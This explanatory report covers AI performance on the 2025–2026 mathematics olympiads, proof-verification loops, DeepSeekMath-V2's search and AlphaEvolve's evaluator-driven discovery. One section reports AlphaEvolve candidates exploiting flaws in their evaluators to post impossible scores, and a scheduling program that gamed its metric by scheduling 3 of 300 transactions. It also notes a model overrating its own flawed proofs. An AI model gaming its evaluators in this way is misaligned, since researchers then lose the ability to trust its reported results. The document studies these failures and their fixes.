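Nobody at these companies chose the olympiad's problems, so the results avoid the selection that affects many other announcements. Chance still had a large effect. Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team, rates olympiad problems on a scale where easy ones score about 5 and the most brutal score 50. In 2025, he rated the first five problems from 5 to 25 and the sixth 50. Epoch AI found only one other year since 2000 in which at least five problems were rated 25 or less.

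A score of 35 in 2025 is therefore consistent with a wide range of abilities, from just managing a medium problem to solving everything short of the very hardest. In its 2024 silver run, AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40, harder than any problem behind the 2025 gold scores. The change from silver to gold is better evidence of progress in speed and in working without translators than of progress on harder mathematics.

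Epoch AI was more impressed by the models' reliability. Each could submit only one solution per problem, and all five of their solutions had no logical gaps. This is an achievement for proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check with certainty. However, a system that writes a thousand drafts and filters them well will look just as reliable from outside as one that writes a single good draft, even though it uses far more compute.

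Problem 1 hints at where the extra computing may have gone. It concerns sets of lines that cover a triangular grid of points. People can see almost at once that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, which reduces the problem to its smallest case. OpenAI's and Google's models reached the same step through paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI guesses that the models lacked the spatial intuition to see this step and needed more thinking time to reach it another way.

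### The same problems with public models

MathArena, a project based mainly at ETH Zurich, tests models on new competitions soon after they take place, before the problems can enter the training data. For the 2025 olympiad, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (*MathArena*, 2025) had each model write 32 proofs for each problem. The model then judged its own proofs in a knockout tournament, and human experts graded the winning proof. The researchers repeated the procedure four times and averaged the scores.

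Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models that existed at the time of the contest, with 13.3 points out of 42. OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out afterwards, scored 16.0. A bronze medal required 19 points. One run through the six problems cost about $108 with Gemini and $54 with GPT-5.

These scores already benefit considerably from sampling. One of the judges looked through some of the 32 raw proofs and estimated that, without selection, the models would have scored below 10 percent, or about 4 points. That is an impression from a partial reading, but it suggests that selection alone may have tripled Gemini's score. "Gemini 2.5 Pro's olympiad score" therefore means little without a description of the procedure.

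In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) then used the same public model to solve five of the six problems. They wrote two detailed prompts and a loop that passes text between them, and did no training. They later got the same result with two other models.

| Model | MathArena, best of 32 | Huang and Yang's loop |
|---|---|---|
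| GPT-5 | 16.0 of 42 points | 5 of 6 problems |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 of 42 points | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 of 42 points | 5 of 6 problems |

(For Grok 4, Huang and Yang cite a higher MathArena baseline of 21.4 percent, or 9 points.)

### How the loop works

The loop begins by prompting the model for a rigorous solution, with instructions not to guess and to present only what it can prove if it cannot solve the whole problem. Huang and Yang found that these first drafts were mostly poor. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per answer, and it nearly always used them all, since even a trivial fact can take a few thousand tokens to prove.

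In the second step, the model reviews its draft and tries to improve it. This helps mainly because a new call gives the model a new thinking allowance, so it can continue from where the last one ran out.

The third step uses a different prompt to make the same model act as an olympiad marker. The model must check the proof line by line and list every fault without repairing any. It sorts the faults into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a claim may be true but the proof has not established it. An optional fourth step reviews the list and deletes any mistaken entries.

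The model then revises its proof in response to the list. If it disagrees with a complaint, the prompt encourages it to make the passage clearer. The revised proof goes back to the marker, and the cycle repeats. The loop accepts a proof only if it passes five separate checks, and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults. Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure until they got a correct solution.

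Requiring five checks can turn a mediocre marker into a good one. Suppose that 5 percent of the proofs it receives are right, and that a single check accepts 95 percent of right proofs and 30 percent of wrong ones. After one check, only 14 percent of the accepted proofs would be right. If the checks were independent, a right proof would pass all five with probability 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, and a wrong one with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. About 94 percent of the accepted proofs would then be right. These figures are illustrative because Huang and Yang did not measure their marker's error rates. They report from experience that it seldom misses a critical error and that another run usually catches one it has missed. Repeated checks would not catch an error that the model cannot recognise.

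### How much of the gap is scaffolding

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same weights in both tests, so training cannot explain the difference. The model must already have had most of the mathematics it needed for five olympiad problems, but it lacked a thinking allowance long enough to finish an argument and a way to find its own mistakes. Best-of-32 selection provides neither, because it only chooses among proofs that the model wrote in a single pass. If the allowance is too short for a complete proof, all 32 may be incomplete.

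The comparison does not fully isolate the contribution of Huang and Yang's pipeline, although they argue that it does, because the two tests counted success differently. MathArena averaged four runs, including failures, while Huang and Yang kept going until they had a correct solution and did not report how many runs that took. They also did not match the amount of computing. Some of the gap between 13 points and five solved problems may be the difference between an average result and the best of an unknown number of tries.

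Huang and Yang's first version also contained hints. For problem 1, they told the model to use mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every whole number by showing that each case follows from the one before. For problem 2, they told it to use analytic geometry, which turns a diagram into equations. They described these as general hints that only narrowed the search, but induction is the key to problem 1, and a person who had not studied the problem would not have known to suggest it. Huang and Yang later removed both hints, changed nothing else, and still obtained correct solutions "at a higher computational cost". The hints were therefore not essential but did save computing time, though Huang and Yang do not say how much. A reader who knew only that the model had found the proof could not have told whether the approach came from a person or from extra computation.

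Epoch AI noted in August 2025 that nobody had independently verified the result. Better evidence came from the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after Huang and Yang had published their code, so they could not have adjusted the prompts to its problems. MathArena ran the code itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7 percent alone, which would have ranked 92nd among the 434 human participants, and 94.5 percent inside the loop, which would have ranked third. The test still did not equalise compute between the model alone and the model inside the loop, but it removes the worry about hints and about Huang and Yang marking their own work.

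The loop failed on problem 6 with all three models. Gemini gave the obvious but wrong answer, 4048, and based its proof on a false claim about how tiles could lie in a grid. More cycles of revision do not help much if the model never comes up with the right idea. OpenAI's and Google's special models solved the same five problems and also failed on the sixth, so the results do not show that their extra training took them beyond what a public model could do with enough scaffolding. The extra training may have reduced the compute needed for success or made success more frequent, but confirming this would require figures for compute and failed attempts.

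### A gold score with published sampling numbers

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model for writing proofs and published most of the numbers that OpenAI and Google had left out. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that models trained to reach correct final answers often accept invalid proofs, even when the flaws are obvious.

Shao and colleagues therefore first trained a model to mark proofs, using sample proofs that mathematicians had scored as 1, 0.5 or 0. This marker could give a flawed proof the right low score while inventing the reasons, so they added a second marker to check whether the reported faults existed. They then trained the model to write proofs that the first marker would accept. When the model wrote and assessed a proof in the same answer, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the marker could easily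 find faults, so they also rewarded it for accurately reporting its own mistakes. This training built into the model much of what Huang and Yang had put into prompts.

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek added a large search:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times.
2. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its checks, preferring those that found a fault.
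3. It writes a new proof for every pair, which makes 512, and adds them to the pool.
4. It repeats the second and third steps up to 16 times, or stops when a proof passes all 64 checks.

A problem that used all 16 rounds would need 64 + 16 × 512 = 8,256 proofs, compared with 32 in MathArena's best-of-32 procedure. At 64 checks per proof, that would be about 528,000 checks for a single olympiad problem. These figures are upper limits. Shao and colleagues do not report how many rounds each solved problem took, and the easier problems may have needed only the first 64 proofs.

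DeepSeek's own experts judged that the search solved five of the six problems from 2025, for 35 points. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Solutions to both contests were public well before the model came out, and its training problems came from a website that collects contest questions, so the olympiad score is weaker evidence of ability on new problems than a score from July would have been. It is still the most informative of the gold scores about inputs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a paper on training open models for the olympiad, classifies the search as a "high-compute search setup".

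For every solved problem, the proof passed all 64 checks. On the others, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. An AI company with a grader this good could have a system write thousands of drafts in private and submit only proofs that were very likely to be right. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google knows whether their models did anything on this scale in July 2025, but given DeepSeek's results, a single clean submission doesn't rule it out.

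### Whether the score is comparable to a student's medal

Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, raised this problem on Mastodon on the day of OpenAI's announcement. He asked readers to imagine different rules for a national team of six students and its adult leader. The leader might give the students several days per problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or allow textbooks and computer algebra. The students might work together on one problem while the leader steers them away from dead ends. They might all write solutions and let the leader submit only the best. If none was good enough, the team might withdraw without anyone knowing it had taken part.

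Although the students would still have produced every proof, a team that could not win bronze under the normal rules might win gold under some of these altered rules. Tao concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI systems with one another or with the contestants without a controlled test whose conditions the companies had not chosen.

Most of the changes to the exam that Tao imagined have a real counterpart. DeepMind in 2024 and ByteDance in 2025 had extra days and rewritten questions. Huang and Yang at first steered their model towards a method. MathArena submitted the best of 32 proofs, although the model selected it. OpenAI had not entered, so it could have kept a poor score private. Tao also imagined a machine that gives students months or years to work during a 4.5-hour exam, which fairly describes what parallel computing can do.

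Dolinar said that the organisers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used and whether people had been involved, or whether the results were reproducible. They could confirm only whether the proofs were correct. Luong and Lockhart end Google's announcement with a similar caveat, that the review of the answers did not cover the system, the processes or the model. "Officially" in their title therefore applies only to the marking. Google and OpenAI are each the only source for their claims that they kept to the time limit and had no human help.

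Parallel thinking can reasonably be considered part of the system if software generates, compares and combines the drafts without human help. A student also tries several approaches on scrap paper and hands in one. By this standard, Gemini's parallel thinking and DeepSeek's search are legitimate, and so is Huang and Yang's loop without the hints. A team leader who picks the best of six papers does not meet the standard, because the leader's judgement comes from outside the system.

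This defence addresses who did the work, but not how much work it took. A student works alone for nine hours, while a system with a thousand parallel lines of thought has a thousand times the working time, and someone has to pay for it. The quantity is irrelevant to whether AI can solve such problems at all, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether the system is more able than a medallist, or whether they could afford to use it on a problem of their own. They also need to know whether they are getting the same system. Epoch AI pointed out that the version of Deep Think on sale in August 2025 was not the one that had scored 35.

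### Perfect scores in 2026

At the next olympiad, in Shanghai in July 2026, AI systems got full marks. Huawei announced 42 points for its system Celia, and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) announced the same for dots-note-3.0. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

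The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention during the test and that the organisers had marked its solutions. The ban on intervention addresses two of Tao's concerns, hints and selection by people. However, the news reports do not give the time allowed, and ByteDance's deadline in 2025 left room for three days of search. The reports also give no figures for parallel attempts or compute.

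An unofficial test suggests that full marks were no longer rare. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported on LinkedIn that all four had scored 42. This was one person's test, but Moalla and colleagues' h1 also produced formal proofs of all six problems with GPT-5.6 Sol, at a total cost of about $48. A year earlier, MathArena had paid more than twice as much for one run of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 13 points. Huawei and Xiaohongshu may have spent far more than $48, but a perfect score no longer required it.

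## AlphaEvolve and its human-written evaluators

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, searches for mathematical objects, such as a tight packing or a shorter procedure for multiplying matrices. The olympiad systems had to write proofs for people, models or Lean to check. With AlphaEvolve, an evaluator scores each object, so nobody has to read a proof to see which of two packings is tighter. But a person has to write the evaluator, and their choices limit what the system can find.

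### How the loop works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what the user supplies: a statement of the problem, an evaluator and a starting program. The starting program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that returns a constant. The user marks the parts that the system may change, and can add equations, papers or advice to the prompt. The system then repeats a cycle:

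1. It draws a program to improve from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model for changes to the code.
3. It applies the changes to make a new program.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores the result.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score.

AlphaEvolve is more likely to reuse high-scoring programs in later prompts, but its database also keeps some variety so that the search does not settle on one idea too early. The May 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash to make many quick proposals and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro to make fewer but better ones.

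AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model calls, compared with millions for FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system of this type. But it can use much more computing per proposal, on the order of 100 hours. A run of 1,000 proposals at that rate would take 100,000 hours of computing, so counting only model calls can greatly underestimate the computing used.

For most mathematical problems, the evolving program is a search procedure. It receives the best object found so far, such as a packing, and a time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, and tries to improve the object. Calling a language model is slow compared with scoring a packing, but one call can start a search through millions of them. Much of the work is therefore ordinary numerical optimisation, using methods that the model chose and combined.

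### A small example

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In the plane, the spheres become coins, and at most six fit around a central coin. Suppose a user asks for seven. If each coin has radius 1, the outer centres must lie at distance 2 from the middle and at least 2 from one another. The evaluator can assign a penalty of 2 − d to each pair of outer coins whose centres are a distance d less than 2 apart. The arrangement is valid if the penalties add up to zero.

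One program might place six coins correctly and put the last directly on top of another. That pair has d = 0, so the total is 2. A second program might space all seven evenly. Neighbouring centres are then 1.736 apart, and the seven penalties of 0.264 add up to about 1.85. Both arrangements are illegal, and an evaluator that only answered yes or no would treat them alike. The penalty ranks the second program higher, which gives the next round something to build on. (Here the search can go no further, because 1.85 is the minimum for seven coins.)

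*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that AlphaEvolve's evaluator for 11 dimensions used the same penalty. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. Because computer arithmetic is inexact, the total penalty never reached exactly zero, but once it fell below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument showed that a valid arrangement had to exist nearby. People supplied the penalty, the tolerance and this argument, while AlphaEvolve supplied the search procedure and the coordinates. The best proven upper limit is 868, so 593 may be far from the true maximum.

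### The results of May 2025

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75 percent of them and improved on it in about 20 percent, or roughly ten problems. The paper gives an approximate success rate, but for a curated set of problems. Tao and the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the problems that yielded discoveries and advised on how to formulate them for the system.

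The improvements varied widely in size, and mathematicians have since overtaken some of them.

| Problem | Earlier figure | AlphaEvolve | Change | Other human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a hexagon holding 12 unit hexagons | 4.000 | 3.942 | 1.5% | later refined by hand |
| Sums and differences of sets (exponent) | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.2% | 1.1731, later |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 0.2% | |
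| Total radius of 26 circles in a square | 2.634 | 2.6358 | 0.07% | later refined slightly |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.06% | 0.3283, earlier |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.0008% | |

AlphaEvolve's result on the uncertainty inequality should probably not count as a record. Novikov and colleagues compared their bound of 0.3521 with a published bound of 0.3523, but a later study by Georgiev and colleagues cites mathematical work that had already reached 0.3283. AlphaEvolve had improved on one line of work without reaching the best result in the literature.

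Extra computing can also change who holds a record. On an inequality about how a function overlaps with itself, AlphaEvolve raised the bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962, a figure that depended on when Georgiev and colleagues stopped the run. Two mathematicians, Boyer and Li, then independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based optimisation, which repeatedly adjusts a function in whichever direction raises its score. Georgiev's team saw their result and restarted AlphaEvolve. After some hours it also found gradient-based methods, and it eventually reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 pieces.

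Matching a known result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may remember the answer. When Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on a classical inequality whose best function is the bell curve, it proposed the bell curve within two iterations. In another experiment, on a bound related to the distribution of prime numbers, they hid which problem the system was working on. It recognised that the right function from number theory was important but scored 0.938, short of the 0.993 that mathematicians reached in the nineteenth century. Hiding the problem also removes legitimate help, so the shortfall does not measure contamination exactly.

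### Multiplying 4 by 4 matrices in 48 steps

AlphaEvolve's best-known result from May 2025 was a procedure for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 by 4 case in 49.

Mathematicians had long ago turned this into a search problem. They represent the multiplication as a three-dimensional table of numbers and try to write the table as a sum of as few simple pieces as possible. Each piece requires one multiplication. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard gradient-based program for finding such sums. The evaluator ran every new version from several random starting points, rounded the entries to whole or half numbers so that the result would be exact, and counted the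 pieces. AlphaEvolve reached 48 pieces after 15 changes to the program, which included adding random noise and rewarding entries close to whole or half numbers.

DeepMind described this as the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years, but only for a particular class of procedures. An earlier DeepMind system had reached 47 multiplications in an arithmetic with only two numbers, 0 and 1. In a footnote, Novikov and colleagues acknowledge other procedures with fewer than 49 multiplications, but unlike AlphaEvolve's, these cannot be reused on blocks of larger matrices. The saving grows with each level of reuse. On a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, five levels of the new procedure take about 10 percent fewer multiplications than five levels of Strassen's. However, the new procedure uses complex numbers, so each multiplication takes more computation for ordinary real matrices.

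The 4 by 4 case was one of 54 matrix sizes the team tried. AlphaEvolve matched the best known multiplication count on 38, improved it on 14 and did worse on two. For some sizes, the team got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program. Mathematicians working at the same time independently found one of the 14 improvements, a way to multiply a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 6 matrix in 90 multiplications.

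### What people added on 67 problems

In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues, including Gómez-Serrano and Tao, reported AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems. They aimed to report everything they tried, even briefly, so the study is a much better guide to failures than the first paper. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution for "most" of the problems, but they do not give an overall count of improvements.

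Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours. Google DeepMind (2025) also said it set up most of its experiments "in a matter of hours". But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Both can be true, since a team that has spent months learning to write evaluators can prepare the next one quickly. Georgiev and colleagues say they got better at prompting with practice, and that an expert on the problem always got much better results than a user who was not.

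Several of their experiments compare runs with and without a hint:

| Problem | Without the hint | Hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest balanced sequence of +1s and −1s | 200 terms | try a multiplicative pattern | 380 terms |
| Difference bases (lower is better) | did not beat 2.6571 | code for a known construction | 2.6390 |
| Hardy–Littlewood inequality, general construction | 1.5 | a published example | about 1.533 |
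| Nikodym sets in a plane with q² points | q² minus a multiple of q log q | the achievable size | about q² − q^(3/2) |

The last hint is the most surprising, because the researchers said only that a smaller set was possible, without describing a method, and AlphaEvolve immediately started to find sets close to that size. Anyone who knows AlphaEvolve's records has a similar hint when trying to reproduce them. Hints were not always enough, though. The longest sequence of the first kind has 1,160 terms, three times as many as AlphaEvolve found with help.

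AlphaEvolve made some improvements without such hints. On a problem comparing the number of sums with the number of differences formed from a set of integers, it raised the bound from 1.0598 to 1.1219. On a closely related problem, it reached only about 1.21 in a few hours, although the answer was known to be at least 1.2715.

### Search mode and generaliser mode

Most of the 67 problems used what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, in which AlphaEvolve evolves the time-limited search procedures described above. This mode produces good objects, but the programs are hard to interpret and each object applies to only one size of the problem. In generaliser mode, the system must write a program that builds a solution for any size, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. The team found that these programs generalised better when the system was given earlier solutions only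 for small sizes.

Generaliser mode is harder, but it can lead to theorems. A Kakeya set over a finite number system contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found several new constructions in three dimensions. Deep Think proved a formula for the size of one of them, and AlphaProof formalised the proof in Lean. In four and five dimensions the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand. The four-dimensional construction was close to one already in the literature, and the four- and five-dimensional constructions improved only the smaller terms of the size formula.

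People contributed more to the work on Nikodym sets, a related problem. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a complicated construction that Deep Think had trouble analysing. The mathematicians simplified it by hand, added ideas from probability and got a better bound than the system had. Tao wrote a separate paper about the result. Because AlphaEvolve had provided a starting point, a headline crediting only the AI or only the mathematicians would be inaccurate.

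### More parallel runs and cheaper models

Georgiev and colleagues tested how compute affected results on one problem, the first of the inequalities about a function's overlap with itself. They compared runs with 2, 5, 10 and 20 parallel threads, where the threads in each run shared their best results. Twenty threads beat the published bound much sooner than two but needed more model calls in total. A research group with a fixed budget and no deadline would therefore do better to run fewer threads for longer.

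They also replaced a strong model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, so its total fees were about 7 to 13 percent of the strong model's. Beating the published bound with many runs of the cheapest model cost a few dollars in model fees. This excludes the processor time for running the evaluators, which grows in proportion to the number of calls.

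The researchers chose this easy problem for these tests partly because its evaluator is fast. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Even so, mixing in a weaker model sometimes worked better than using only the strongest one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's ideas are usually poorer but add variety.

### Candidates that exploited the evaluator

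An evaluator's code may not measure what its author intended. The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried involved the integral of a function, which the evaluator estimated by sampling. AlphaEvolve eventually proposed highly irregular functions that exploited gaps in the sampling and got impossibly high scores. The team later restricted the system to functions made of equal steps, and it improved several related bounds using functions of this form.

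Another problem was to find the fewest triangles possible in networks with a given number of connections. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each plotted as a point on a graph. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area scored better. The true curve bulges upwards between some of its points, so a straight line could pass below it. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much area as it could and scored better than the proven optimum. The researchers replaced the lines with ones that provably never fall below the curve, and AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct answer.

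In both cases the score was too good to be true, and the team noticed. On an open problem with no proven limit, an exploit that raised the score moderately could pass for a discovery. The earlier formula for the share of accepted answers that are correct treats a verifier's error rate as fixed, but an evolutionary search makes errors more common because a candidate that exploits a loophole scores highly and becomes a parent of later candidates.

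Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found programs that exploited the scoring in a scheduling task outside mathematics. One program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of 300 transactions. In the worst run, the 69 top-ranked distinct programs all used the same exploit. When the researchers admitted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the search strategy's apparent fivefold advantage over plain sampling fell to 2 percent.

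For mathematical objects, the usual remedy is to check the final candidate more strictly than earlier ones. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes used a fast evaluator with ordinary computer arithmetic and a slower one with exact fractions. Outsiders can also easily check a finished packing or set of integers without trusting the evaluator that guided the search.

### Where AlphaEvolve fell short

In some of its failures among the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve was looking for counterexamples to several famous conjectures, including Sidorenko's conjecture about networks and Crouzeix's conjecture about matrices. These conjectures may be true, in which case there was nothing to find, and the failed searches are weak evidence of the system's ability.

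AlphaEvolve's results are more informative when a better object is known to exist. It matched the published records for spreading small numbers of points over a sphere but fell slightly behind for 50 points or more. It did not beat any record for the Heilbronn problem in a square, which asks how to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible, but it improved the record for an equilateral triangle. On a problem about splitting a factorial into large factors, it improved on its benchmark in 20 cases. Integer programming, an older method for optimisation with whole numbers, later found the exact answers, which AlphaEvolve had reached in only ten of the 20 cases.

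Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics when nobody has spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They consider it unsuited to problems that need a deep new idea. They made this judgement in 2025, and it applies to this kind of search with the Gemini models of the time.

The system's speed was still an advantage. Earlier mathematicians had used months of processor time to find seven infinitely long, equal cylinders that all touch one another. In two hours, AlphaEvolve found an approximate arrangement accurate enough to be completed by a rigorous proof. On a question about the roots of polynomials, the researchers expected AlphaEvolve to confirm their description of the possible values, but its examples showed that they had overlooked a constraint. They then proposed two inequalities,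 which another mathematician later proved.

### Evolution against plain sampling

AlphaEvolve's successes could come from the evolutionary search, or from a capable model with many tries and a good evaluator. Novikov and colleagues tested this by removing one component at a time on two tasks, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. A variant that always gave the model the original starting program, so it could not build on its own progress, did clearly worse with the same amount of compute. Using only a small model also gave worse results, as did leaving background on the problem out of the prompts.

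AlphaEvolve was closed at the time, so researchers elsewhere could not repeat the test on it and worked with open versions instead. (AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google Cloud customers since July 2026, according to an updated announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).) *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced an open version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach does not depend on Google's private software.

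Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared an open system, ShinkaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. The first method asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second works in rounds and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, whatever their scores. Every method had $20 per problem and the same minimal prompt. These are five of the nine results:

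| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Heilbronn, 11 points in a triangle | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

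Sampling in rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on four. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. This suggests that letting the model see earlier work can be enough, without an elaborate system for choosing which programs to keep. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is loose because the simple methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model than AlphaEvolve had in May 2025. Gideoni and colleagues could also afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

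The kissing number is the clearest exception, as none of the $20 methods came near AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve's budget for that problem is unknown but was probably much higher, and its set-up contained more expert knowledge. ShinkaEvolve, which is also an evolutionary system, did worst, so evolutionary search alone cannot explain the gap.

Oved and colleagues made a stricter comparison, testing three evolutionary strategies against independent sampling on five tasks. Researchers usually allow each method the same number of candidate programs, but evolutionary prompts contain earlier programs, so each candidate uses about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. With equal token budgets, evolution led by 5 percent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons and by 23 to 28 percent in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. Gideoni and colleagues also found that independent sampling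 fell well behind sampling in rounds on Heilbronn, where a long series of small improvements to the same program works well.

Even a margin of 5 percent or less can matter, because records in this field are often set by much smaller ones. On circle packing, evolution beat sampling by 1 to 4 percent, while AlphaEvolve's record beat the previous one by 0.07 percent. The final doubling of the number of samples brought no improvement on that problem, but the evolutionary runs were still improving when the comparison ended. Sampling may therefore be an inexpensive way to get close to a record and still be unable to break it.

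The ranking of evolutionary strategies also depends on the compute budget. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found a task where the strategy that looked worst in a single run was the best when they took the top result from 40 runs. Researchers who report only one run of each method could easily pick the wrong strategy as the best.

### What the formulation is worth

Gideoni and colleagues found that how people set up a problem can matter more than the search. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for packing 26 circles includes the best known result and advice to place larger circles near the centre. All three runs with this prompt reached the system's published record, compared with one of three runs with a minimal prompt.

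The uncertainty inequality shows a larger effect. It concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which breaks the function down into waves. Any suitable function gives an upper bound, and smaller bounds are better, but whoever writes the evaluator has to decide which functions the program may try.

| Functions the search could use | Human result | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of Hermite polynomials (May 2025) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 |
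| Wider class chosen by Gideoni and colleagues | | 0.3482 |
| Laguerre polynomials, following earlier mathematicians | 0.3283 | 0.3216 |

Within the first class, AlphaEvolve improved the bound by 0.0002, and all three $20 methods reached the same value. Widening the class improved it by another 0.0039, about 20 times as much, whichever method was used. The change to Laguerre polynomials, which mathematicians had made before AlphaEvolve existed, improved it by even more. The best bound that Georgiev and colleagues cite, 0.3102, comes from unpublished work by Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves. The best function in that work seems to have a form that AlphaEvolve's set-up could not represent well.

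For this problem, most of the gain came from people's choice of functions, and the kind of search made no visible difference. On Heilbronn problems, the search contributed much more. For difference bases, the improvement depended on code that a person supplied, though AlphaEvolve still had to find a way to use it. The 48-step multiplication combined a formulation from the human literature with a search procedure that the system changed 15 times. In ablations on that kind of task, evolution, a stronger model and background in the prompt all helped, but nobody has published an experiment that measures how much each part contributed to the 48-step result.

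### Which problems have an evaluator

Google Research's *AI as a research partner* observes that an AI method for mathematics needs either a correctness check that a computer can run or an expert who certifies the result. AlphaEvolve works best with a score that improves gradually as a candidate gets better. Problems about packings, point arrangements, sets of integers and step functions often have such a score. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) builds a benchmark from hard problems whose answers a program can check without a formal proof.

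Many questions suit this approach only in part. A single good example can prove that a quantity is at least some value, but proving that nothing does better requires an argument about every possible example. Georgiev and colleagues could use AlphaEvolve to raise the kissing number's lower bound but had no comparable way to lower the upper bound of 868. They also applied it to Problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad, which OpenAI's and Google's models had failed to solve. It found an optimal arrangement of tiles, but a contestant would also have had to prove that no arrangement used fewer.

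An evaluator can score candidate counterexamples, but the score may give little guidance for the search. Erdős and Gyárfás conjectured that a network in which every point has at least three connections must contain a loop whose length is a power of two. AlphaEvolve's evaluator counted such loops and penalised them. A network with one of these loops scores better than a network with ten, but it may be no closer to a counterexample.

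Statements about what happens as numbers grow without limit are harder still, because a program can test only finite cases. On a problem about sums and products of sets, AlphaEvolve used number systems with about a billion elements and found examples slightly better than the expected long-run rate. The mathematicians concluded that the advantage came from the systems' small size and would disappear as the systems grew. For claims like these, and for most theorems, the only adequate check is a proof. Lean can check a proof automatically, but it returns only a yes or a no, with no score to show which of two failed proofs was closer.

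## Searches through the Erdős problems

Erdős posed thousands of questions, many of which ask for a proof that an evaluator like AlphaEvolve's could not score. They are still the usual test of AI on open mathematics, mainly because a website lists more than a thousand of them. Two teams at Google DeepMind have each run an AI system on hundreds of the listed problems and reported how many they attempted along with the successes. Their papers let readers calculate success rates and show how much those rates depend on what counts as a solution.

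### Why the list suits AI

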